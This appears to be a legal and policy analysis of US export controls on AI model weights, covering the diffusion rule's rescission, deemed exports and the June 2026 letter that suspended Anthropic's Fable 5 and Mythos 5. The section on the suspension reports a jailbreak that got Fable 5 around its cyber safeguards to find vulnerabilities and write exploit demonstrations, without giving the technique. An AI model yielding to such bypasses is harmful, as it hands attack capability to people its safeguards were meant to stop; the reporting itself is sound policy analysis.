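The Brazilian company might have faced legal risk too. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids people to buy, store, use or service an item if they know someone violated the regulations in exporting it. If the original export was a violation, the prohibition could extend to a data center that later hosted the weights. Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the diffusion rule and to treat the exposure as a business risk.

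Exporters also could not safely rely on the parts of the rule that helped them. One license exception allowed limited chip exports to most countries, but a company using it was relying on a text that BIS had publicly disavowed. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear whether provisions that merely wrote earlier BIS guidance into the regulations were still valid.

If anyone had enforced the rule, an American developer could have complied fairly simply by sending weights only to recipients and facilities that qualified for License Exception AIA, though the storage conditions would have made this expensive from January 15, 2026.

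### What the November 2026 rule removed

BIS finally rescinded the diffusion rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule mostly about chips in foreign data centers. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The document is 132 pages long, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), and one of the four parts of BIS's summary covers the rescission.

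The November rule removed 4E091 from the control list, Morrison Foerster reports. Gayed lists the other deletions that concern weights:

- section 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights
- the license requirement for weights in section 742.6
- License Exception AIA
- red flag 28, the warning to cloud providers
- the definition of "model weights"

Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some of the diffusion rule, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of section 734.9(h), the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS therefore still has jurisdiction over many foreign-made chips, but training a model on them no longer brings the weights under the EAR.

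No control on weights replaced 4E091. In May 2025, WilmerHale had said the administration might reimpose controls on closed weights or even restrict open ones, but the November rule did neither. The changes that BIS and Morrison Foerster describe concern chips, the data centers that use them and the factories that make them. As before January 2025, weights have no entry of their own on the control list but are still subject to end-use controls and is-informed letters, such as the one BIS sent Anthropic in June 2026. As the regulations are written, an American company could now send the weights of its best closed model to an ordinary Chinese online retailer without a license, as long as it knew of no prohibited use or restricted party. Under 4E091, the company would have needed a license, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial.

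In the November rule, BIS also replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", and cites Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the name has changed, so "advanced SI semiconductors" are what BIS used to call advanced AI chips, and the rule is not limited to systems more capable than today's.

### The May 2025 statement on training

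On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also published guidance on how its existing end-use controls apply to AI training. BIS's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) deals with models that will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a party knows that a model is for such a use, three activities may require a license:

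1. exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider, or anyone else, knowing that the recipient will use them to train the model for a company headquartered in one of those countries
2. transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or use for the same purpose
3. as an American, providing support or services that may assist the training

BIS also said it might add foreign companies that trained such models to its Entity List, even if they had broken no rule. Foreign parties on the list need a license to receive American items.

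The statement created no new regulation, but WilmerHale argues that it can give exporters "knowledge" in the legal sense. A company that has read BIS's warning and sells thousands of chips to a cloud provider with Chinese military customers can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk. Baker McKenzie concluded that sellers should actively confirm that the model has no such use.

BIS wrote 4E091 to keep finished American models from leaving the country, whatever their intended use, and it applied only above 10²⁶ operations. The policy statement instead aims to stop other countries from making their own models for certain purposes. It has no threshold, so even a small model for designing nerve agents could trigger it, while a much larger one for translation would not.

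The two overlap a little in the third activity. An American who handed over existing weights as a starting point for a Chinese military-intelligence model would arguably be assisting its training, but the end-use rules already required a license for that export.

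## When does showing weights to a foreign national count as an export?

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing weights to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so an American laboratory with foreign staff may be exporting its weights every working day. Now that 4E091 is gone, it rarely needs a license to do so. But if BIS listed weights again, or imposed a license requirement on the laboratory by letter, the laboratory would have to work out which employees the rule applies to and what they can do with a file of weights before their access counts as an export.

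### Who is a foreign person, and from where?

According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the rule applies to every foreign national except permanent residents (green-card holders), people who have become US citizens, and protected persons such as refugees. It therefore covers tourists, visiting students, diplomats, and even an engineer who has worked for the same company on a temporary visa for nine years. Once she gets a green card, the company no longer needs a license to show her controlled technology. Employers face this question when they petition for a work visa, because Form I-129 includes a deemed-export certification, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* explains.

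The export goes to the country where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is Canadian for this purpose. If she then became a permanent resident of the United Arab Emirates, showing her technology would be an export to the Emirates, even if she still had a Canadian passport.

BIS had long applied this test as policy before writing it into the regulations in 2016. Presumably, the reasoning is that a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency best predicts where she will take what she learns. The test also gives the employer only one country to check. The State Department's rules for weapons are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under those rules, a release is an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency. The same engineer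 would therefore count as Iranian too.

The BIS test can be hard to apply because employers struggle to tell what counts as permanent residency in another country. BIS agreed in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that complaints about this had merit, but left them for a later rule.

### What is a release?

BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it with one. Letting a visitor glance at a machine is not necessarily a release, because the glance may not reveal how to build it. BIS also explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. If a foreign engineer's account can open a folder of controlled files, no release occurs until she opens it.

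This definition suits blueprints better than weights. An engineer who scrolled through a model with 70 billion weights, viewing a thousand per second, would need more than two years to see them all and would learn hardly anything about how to build such a model. If only human inspection counted, showing someone weights would almost never qualify as a release.

The deemed-export rule covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology. One commenter found "otherwise transferring" confusing, but BIS kept it because it regards releases as only one kind of transfer. Giving a foreign engineer her own copy of the weights is therefore probably a deemed export even if she never looks at them.

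A person who uses a password or decryption key to transfer technology to herself has caused a release. She needs whatever authorization an export to her would need, even if she didn't know the file was controlled. Someone who just gives her the password or key needs authorization only if he knows that this will lead to an unauthorized release. BIS wanted to hold the thief responsible for a theft, so a company whose database is hacked has not released anything unless it conspired with the hacker or stored the file there knowing it would be stolen.

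### Technology, source code or object code?

The deemed-export rule covers source code because a programmer who reads it can learn how the program works and write something similar. It leaves out object code, the compiled version, because a reader can learn very little from it. This exclusion applies only to releases to people, so sending object code out of the country is still an export.

The case for treating weights as technology is fairly strong. The regulations define technology as information necessary for any of several activities, joined by "or", so information necessary only for the "operation" of an item can qualify. Some commenters on the proposed definition asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to replace "necessary" with "required", which has a special meaning in the regulations, but BIS refused in its 2016 final rule. In the diffusion rule, BIS described AI models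 as "software programs" that produce meaningless outputs without trained weights. On this description, the program is the item and the weights are information necessary to operate it, which avoids the awkwardness of calling weights information about themselves.

When BIS listed weights as technology, it also exempted many employees from the deemed-export requirement. It would not have needed the exemption if it had thought of weights as object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover.

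A developer could reply that the files a program needs to run are part of the program, and that weights are the part most like object code. Software produces them, machines use them, and people can't read them, so the reason for excluding object code from the rule applies to weights almost perfectly. But weights, unlike object code, are not instructions. They are even less like source code, which people write and read. Under the current wording, weights fit best as technology, though a court that cared more about the purpose of the object-code exclusion might disagree.

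The classification changes the result for a French engineer at a laboratory in California:

| If weights are | She copies them to her laptop in the laboratory | She takes the unencrypted laptop to France |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Deemed export to France | Export to France |
| Source code | Deemed export to France | Export to France |
| Object code | Not an export | Export to France |
| Neither software nor technology | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

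Suppose that instead of copying the file, she types a command that loads the weights from a server into the memory of the laboratory's chips. She sees a progress bar and then a message that the model is ready. Even if weights are technology, this may not be a deemed export, since she has seen none of the numbers and has no copy. On the other hand, she has used her credentials to move the weights, and she may be able to copy them from the machine that now holds them. BIS has not resolved this, and a cautious company would treat loading as a release. (Whether the model's answers to her prompts release anything is a separate question.)

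A company could ask BIS to classify its weights, but under BIS's regulations, nobody may rely on a classification as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR. A developer that believed its weights were neither software nor technology would still have to establish that elsewhere.

### Encrypted weights

Encryption makes it easier for a laboratory to work with foreign staff and data centers. Being able to access properly encrypted technology does not count as a release, so a foreign engineer can manage the disks that hold encrypted weights as long as she cannot decrypt them.

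To send weights abroad under the exclusion for end-to-end encryption, a company must keep the file encrypted from before it leaves the sender's security boundary until it is inside the recipient's. Each boundary must lie within a single country, so a company cannot treat its worldwide network as one boundary. Only the sender and recipient may have the means to decrypt the file, which rules out a cloud provider that holds the keys. BIS accepts encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, or anything at least as effective. Data that only passes through an arms-embargoed country on the internet does not count as stored there.

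Under the exclusion, a laboratory in California can keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Dublin without exporting them. Running the model there is harder to fit within the exclusion, because the chips need the weights unencrypted. If an Irish engineer decrypts the file, she releases the weights to herself, which requires the same authorization as an export to her.

The answer is less clear if only American employees hold the keys. The regulations allow the sender and recipient to be the same person, so the company could argue that it sent the weights to itself and did not reveal them to any foreigner. I doubt BIS would readily accept this argument for controlled weights, because the diffusion rule set detailed conditions for storing them abroad.

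### Permanent regular employees

Without an exemption, 4E091 would have required American laboratories to get a license for every foreign employee who handled the weights of a controlled model. The Bureau of Industry and Security avoided this by exempting deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or one of the 18 other listed places. The employee's nationality did not matter, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American company qualified, while a British citizen at a Brazilian company's office in California did not.

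The definition of such an employee comes from another part of the EAR. It covers people employed for at least a year and some contractors. A contractor must have a long-term relationship with the company, work at its facilities or wherever it assigns her, work full time and only for it, follow its direction, and sign a nondisclosure certification. If a staffing agency supplied her, the agency can have no other role in her work.

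The exemption did not cover summer interns, most visiting students, freelancers with more than one client, or the staff of companies from unlisted countries. Read literally, though, it did cover permanent employees of companies from listed countries even when their employer did not own the weights. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a British security firm, for example, could have examined an American laboratory's weights in California without a license.

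The exemption may not have helped Iranian employees, because it applied only to the worldwide license requirement for weights, and 4E091 had a separate antiterrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea. An Iranian engineer who had not later obtained citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere would apparently have needed a license even as a permanent employee of an American company.

It is hard to tell how BIS would have treated an application for a person outside the exemption. The regulation set a presumption of denial for end users "headquartered" outside the listed countries, a term that doesn't fit individuals such as freelance engineers.

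### Should the rule follow nationality?

The argument for restricting deemed exports is that it is unusually easy to lose control of weights. In the diffusion rule, BIS worried that anyone who stole them could copy them and send them anywhere in the world instantly. A rule that stopped a company from sending weights to Beijing, but let any visitor from Beijing copy them in San Francisco, would be easy to evade.

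The argument against applying the deemed-export rule to weights is that American AI research depends heavily on foreigners. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures overstate how many people the rule would affect, since some of the researchers from China will have green cards or US citizenship. But a laboratory that had to take weights away from the rest while it waited for licenses would lose a good deal of work. The Bureau of Industry and Security has recognized that such losses are possible, and in an earlier rule on advanced technologies it asked the public how a deemed-export control would affect them.

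The case for the rule depends largely on how well nationality predicts who will leak. The rule does nothing to stop an American citizen from selling the weights, and it no longer applies to a Chinese citizen once she has a green card. BIS already uses a different test for some foreign companies. A foreign company authorized to receive controlled technology can often share it with employees from other countries after screening them for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel, business relationships or a salary from there. The company must also have them sign nondisclosure agreements and keep records of the screening. American laboratories have no equivalent option under the regulations for their own foreign staff. Extending the test to these laboratories seems better than either exempting all permanent employees or licensing each one, though it would cost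 more to run and people could hide their contacts.

A control on weights also misses much of what a departing researcher knows. BIS noted in the diffusion rule that developers of closed models had secret methods for getting more capability from the same amount of computing, yet 4E091 covered only the trained parameters. A researcher who goes home and explains those methods to a colleague may well be exporting technology, but she will usually not need a license if that technology is not on the control list.

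### A Chinese engineer under three sets of rules

Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa has worked full-time for an American AI company for two years. She has no citizenship or permanent residency outside China. Her manager wants her to copy the weights of an unpublished model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, to a machine in the company's California laboratory so that she can fine-tune it. Suppose also that weights count as technology under export law and that no open model is good enough to exempt this one from export controls.

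Under the diffusion rule, giving her the copy would have been a deemed export of a 4E091 item to China. The company would not have needed a license, because it was American and she was a permanent regular employee. It would have needed one if she had been on a three-month contract. The exemption covered only deemed exports, so she could not have downloaded the weights while visiting her parents in Shanghai.

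**With no listing**, as now, giving her the copy is still a deemed export to China, but the weights are EAR99, so the company needs no license unless it knows of a prohibited use or user, for instance that she plans to pass the file to Chinese military intelligence. It would not have needed a license for the three-month contractor either.

**Under an is-informed letter** requiring a license to export these weights to China, the company could not give her the copy until BIS granted one. The employee exemption would not help, because it applied only to the diffusion rule's own requirement and ended with that rule. BIS would have to write a new exemption into the letter. In the meantime, the company could encrypt the weights, keep the keys from her and move her to another model. It could also argue that weights are object code, in which case giving her a copy inside the United States would not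 be an export. But that reading is untested, and the company would face criminal penalties if it willfully broke the rules. BIS could also try to rule out the argument by writing the letter to cover foreign nationals' access, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

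## How did export law take two deployed models offline in June 2026?

Anthropic received its is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, 2026. Three days earlier it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic's software passed questions about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive cybersecurity. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the program in early June.

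Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a license for any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model to a foreign person. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, and Lutnick warned that failure would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*.

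As written, the order left US citizens and green-card holders free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models online. Allied countries lost access too, and Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused the British prime minister's request for an exemption.

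Anthropic might have been able to comply without taking the models offline. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", because in his view using a hosted model is not an export. On that reading, Anthropic could have kept the service running and only cut off foreign employees who handled the weights. But it would have risked prison for its executives on an untested legal argument, and it had only an hour and a half to decide.

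### What did Lutnick cite?

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review. Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), a provision of ECRA.

Section 744.22 would have stopped the American company in the earlier example from sending its model to a Chinese military-intelligence bureau. Paragraph (b) lets BIS extend the rule by letter to other transactions that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in China, Russia, Venezuela and some other countries. BIS could use this power without a control-list entry for models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds a factual basis for concern about that risk in the models' reported offensive capabilities.

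The order is hard to justify on this ground because it covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on the same ground. Commerce could answer that items often reach China through buyers elsewhere, like the German manufacturer in the earlier example, but Lutnick's order treated every foreigner as that kind of buyer. A Norwegian engineer at Anthropic is not obviously more likely than her American colleague to help Chinese military intelligence, yet the order restricted only the Norwegian. The Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

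Section 4817 suits the subject better because it lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier AI model is a natural candidate, but using the section raises a procedural problem. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists twelve questions that two Democratic and two Republican House members sent to Lutnick on June 18. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, section 4817 requires before the department can identify a technology as emerging.

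Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that an is-informed letter, unlike a license application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a reasonable defense of a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't answer the House members' question about how Commerce identifies an emerging technology.

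Both authorities also require a controllable item. Lutnick named the "models", whereas the diffusion rule had listed only weights. To meet the definition of technology, the models must be necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not name one. The omission would matter less for weights alone than for a whole online service.

### Two accounts of the bypass

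Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in the letter, but both sides trace the order to a reported jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 to get around its cyber safeguards. Anthropic says that researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors and computing suppliers, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities.

In Rozenshtein's summary of the government's side, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a "highly credible trusted partner" had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar complaint from a senior official, who blamed the company's handling of the vulnerability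 for the loss of trust.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, describes a narrow bypass used to find a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said that other public models could find them without a bypass, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

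On June 30, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. But it said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. If so, keeping this ability from Chinese military intelligence achieved very little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also called the threat overstated in an open letter.

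These tests cover what the Amazon researchers reported, but they can't rule out that someone might have used a similar method to get more out of a model as strong as Fable 5, which is presumably what worried officials. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced models, tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old safeguards were too weak to leave in place, but this account of it comes from Anthropic, the company CAISI was testing.

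The disagreement is partly about what should count as dangerous. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test, under which a model is dangerous only if it gives an adversary something they couldn't already get elsewhere, from a capability test, under which having the dangerous ability is enough, whatever other models can do. Anthropic's defense works only under the incremental-risk test. The argument for the capability test is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. But according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, which a consistent capability test would also have caught.

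Another explanation would fit section 744.22 better than the jailbreak does. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a related report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report rested on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter. Even if the report was true, it would be a reason to cut off particular Mythos customers, not the public users of Fable 5.

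The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Both made it harder for outsiders to take the government's account on trust, though neither proves anything about Lutnick's motives.

### Eighteen days

The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on June 26, after two weeks of talks. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that the company no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor reported more than 100 approved organizations, all American. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

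The order had never required a license to serve an American company's American staff. These organizations gained permission for their foreign employees to use the model, so Anthropic could turn it on for a whole company without checking each employee's nationality. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic knew who its customers were, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick's withdrawal letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments.

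Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for joint research.

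The government kept some control over access to AI models after the license requirement ended. On the day Lutnick lifted the requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, although it no longer needed an export license to do so. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, although no public order required this.

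### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to vacate the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction against enforcement.

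ECRA largely prevents companies from challenging BIS's reasoning, so Legion argued that the government had exceeded its statutory powers. It relied on its contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency sanctions powers. This argument looks weaker because Lutnick had cited ECRA, which has no such exemption.

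Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the case settled nothing about either authority Lutnick cited. This could easily happen again, because a developer that can get an order lifted in under three weeks by negotiating has little reason to sue, and once the order is lifted, its customers have nothing to challenge.

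### How did officials defend the order?

After the partial restoration, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass presented the department's speed as a virtue, saying that in two weeks it had kept America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". Critics tend to underrate the argument for acting fast. If the jailbreak had been as grave as Sacks said, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used it while BIS drafted a rule. But urgency is a better reason for a temporary stop than for withholding the reasons, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern.

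For four days, customers could not read the order that had cut them off, and they saw it then only because Bloomberg had obtained a copy. The specific terms of Anthropic's commitments are still undisclosed, according to Spencer Fane, which represented Legion and so had a side in the dispute. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at the July hearing that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

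At the same hearing, a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a Republican asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before giving it more money for enforcement, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He still expected more rules on the release of frontier models, and pointed to a June 2 executive order as the framework for now.

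Under that executive order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it. The president expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. The framework is hard to call voluntary given that requirement and Kessler's statement to the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

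In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. In June, the government had no published standard for doing so. Hoefer observes that CAISI could already test what models can do, but the government had not said which results would lead to which restrictions. The withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

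BIS had a more open option that would still have been fairly quick. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials identify the technical features that concern them, BIS could publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Every developer could then check its own models against the entry. The entry's usefulness would depend on how much BIS disclosed about its measurements, and the June 2 order requires officials to develop a classified process for deciding which frontier models the order covers.

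## Is using a model over the internet an export?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter could keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 only if letting them use it was an export, reexport or transfer of the model.

Suppose a translator in Toronto types a question into a chatbot that runs in a data center in Oregon. Chips there compute an answer using the model weights in their memory, and the data center sends her perhaps three kilobytes of text. If the company has exported anything, it is either the answer sent to Toronto or the model itself, which stayed in Oregon.

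The translator's case depends on whether the company has sent an item out of the country. For a French engineer who uses the same chatbot from San Francisco, the deemed-export rule matters instead. Putting weights back on the control list, or in the holding category that Mayer Brown suggested, would not change the answer for either user, because a listing determines which exports need a license, not what counts as an export.

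### What has BIS said about cloud computing?

In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that selling computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. If the provider also sent software or instructions that were not publicly available, those would be subject to the EAR. BIS added that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Anthropic took its models offline in June because it could not check its own customers' nationality.

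The opinion is a weaker precedent for chatbots than it looks. The customers in 2009 supplied their own data, and the provider could not see what they were running. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter because a customer who exported the results got the main benefit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarizes this as a rule about data that users place on the cloud and retrieve from it. A chatbot user instead receives an answer that the company's own model produced.

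The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the translator's case. It concerned users who run a seller's application on the seller's server without downloading it, which is also how people use a hosted model. BIS found no export of software, so it required no license, even for foreign government users of certain restricted encryption programs. If a model is software, this opinion nearly settles the translator's case.

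But BIS also wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" without explaining what it meant. This matters because technology is the category that best fits model weights. The more natural reading is that the data sent back to the user could be controlled technology. BIS probably did not mean that running a program exports the know-how inside it, since the user receives only processed data. BIS warned in the 2009 opinion that different facts could bring different obligations, so neither opinion gives a chatbot provider a firm guarantee.

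In its 2016 rule on definitions, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions: no one may service an item involved in an export violation, and Americans may not provide services they know will assist certain weapons programs. The same rule does not treat potential access as a release, so the Harvard Law Review argues that a Fable user, who never sees the weights, has received no release of the model. That argument is a good one in the case of the French engineer in San Francisco.

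However, the 2016 rule does not exempt everything a company calls a service. BIS wrote that it regulates exports of technology and software whether or not they are connected with a service. An engineering consultant who emails controlled designs to a client abroad is exporting them, even though the client is paying for advice.

The exception for weapons programs gives the government some power over hosted models even if using them is not an export. BIS told the company in 2009 that the exception applied to cloud providers, and it has since extended the restriction to support for military intelligence. An American company that knowingly let a Chinese military-intelligence bureau use its chatbot could therefore need a license. But Lutnick did not cite this restriction, and it would not justify cutting off a translator in Toronto, because it depends on what the customer is doing.

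### Does distillation turn access into a transfer?

The government would first argue that access lets foreigners copy the model by distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to argue that this risk makes access equivalent to a release. The Review notes that Anthropic has repeatedly warned of foreign laboratories, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, extracting its models' abilities this way.

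Distillation doesn't literally copy the model, because the student model has its own weights. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example is the size of about 670 million three-kilobyte answers, and none of those answers would contain the weights. Commerce could fairly reply that this matters little, because a competitor wants the model's abilities and can get some of them from far fewer answers.

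A better reply is that most users are not distilling anything. The translator could save the answers she receives and train a model on them, but that possibility is not a release, just as potential access to a controlled file is not.

The Harvard Law Review also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can, with time and difficulty, work back from object code to something like the source code, yet BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If a French engineer in San Francisco can receive an entire compiled program without an export, it would be odd to find one when she only queries a program on someone else's machine. This comparison doesn't help the translator in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an export. For her, the simpler argument is that nobody sent her the model in any form.

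The diffusion rule dealt with distillation by controlling some student models, not access to the teacher. A later bill, from October 2026, would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

Commerce would have a stronger case against a laboratory it caught sending millions of systematic queries. Even then, it would have to identify the item the developer had exported. The model never left its servers, so the best candidate is the collection of answers.

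### Are the answers technology?

Rozenshtein suggests that a model's individual answers may be controlled exports. The EAR cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, so an answer that gave a foreign user the information needed to build such software could itself count as "technology" under the EAR. This argument avoids the problem with release, because the user receives the answer.

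The government's best argument is that a model's answers can themselves be exports, and for some answers this is probably right. If an American engineer emailed unpublished design details for a controlled machine tool to a customer abroad, she would be exporting technology. It is hard to see why the result should differ if her company's model wrote the email. Answers that contain computer code raise a similar issue, since a working program is software and the provider has sent it across the border.

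Very few answers would need a license on this theory. The translator's corrected paragraph isn't information necessary to develop or use any controlled item. An answer that only repeats published information is outside the EAR. Most remaining technology is probably not on the control list, so the provider could usually send it to an ordinary user in Canada or Brazil without a license. Even in cybersecurity, the list entry for technology used to develop "intrusion software" excludes exchanges of information for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. If a security team in Norway asked Fable 5 to find flaws in the team's code so that it could report and fix them, the exchange might well fall within that exclusion.

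The theory would still be uncomfortable for providers. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving a violation was willful, and a provider cannot know in advance everything its model will write. A cautious company would have to screen answers by subject and the user's country, then block those that might need a license. Companies already screen for dangerous answers, but their safety categories do not match the control list.

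Lutnick's letter did not take this approach because, as the Harvard Law Review points out, it named the two models rather than any of their answers. The Review adds that answers a model has not yet written amount to potential access at most. Rozenshtein's theory could justify requiring a license to send exploit code to certain users, but it does not explain why Anthropic would need one to let a Canadian use the models for an ordinary task such as translating a letter.

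### Can a letter stop the export before it happens?

The third argument is about timing. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) finds the government's case persuasive. On this reading, officials who think a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities should stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would need a preventive argument like this to justify banning all foreign access, and that the argument would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

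Prevention is a good reason to require a license before an export, and is-informed letters exist for this purpose. But a letter only adds a license requirement to exports that did not need a license before, and doesn't turn other activities into exports. Loveless assumes that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 is a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chip controls at the State Department and the White House, also found it a little unclear how the government's powers combined to regulate access to a hosted model, but he thought there were probably ways to do it. He was speaking on Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026), a podcast recorded before he had seen the letter.

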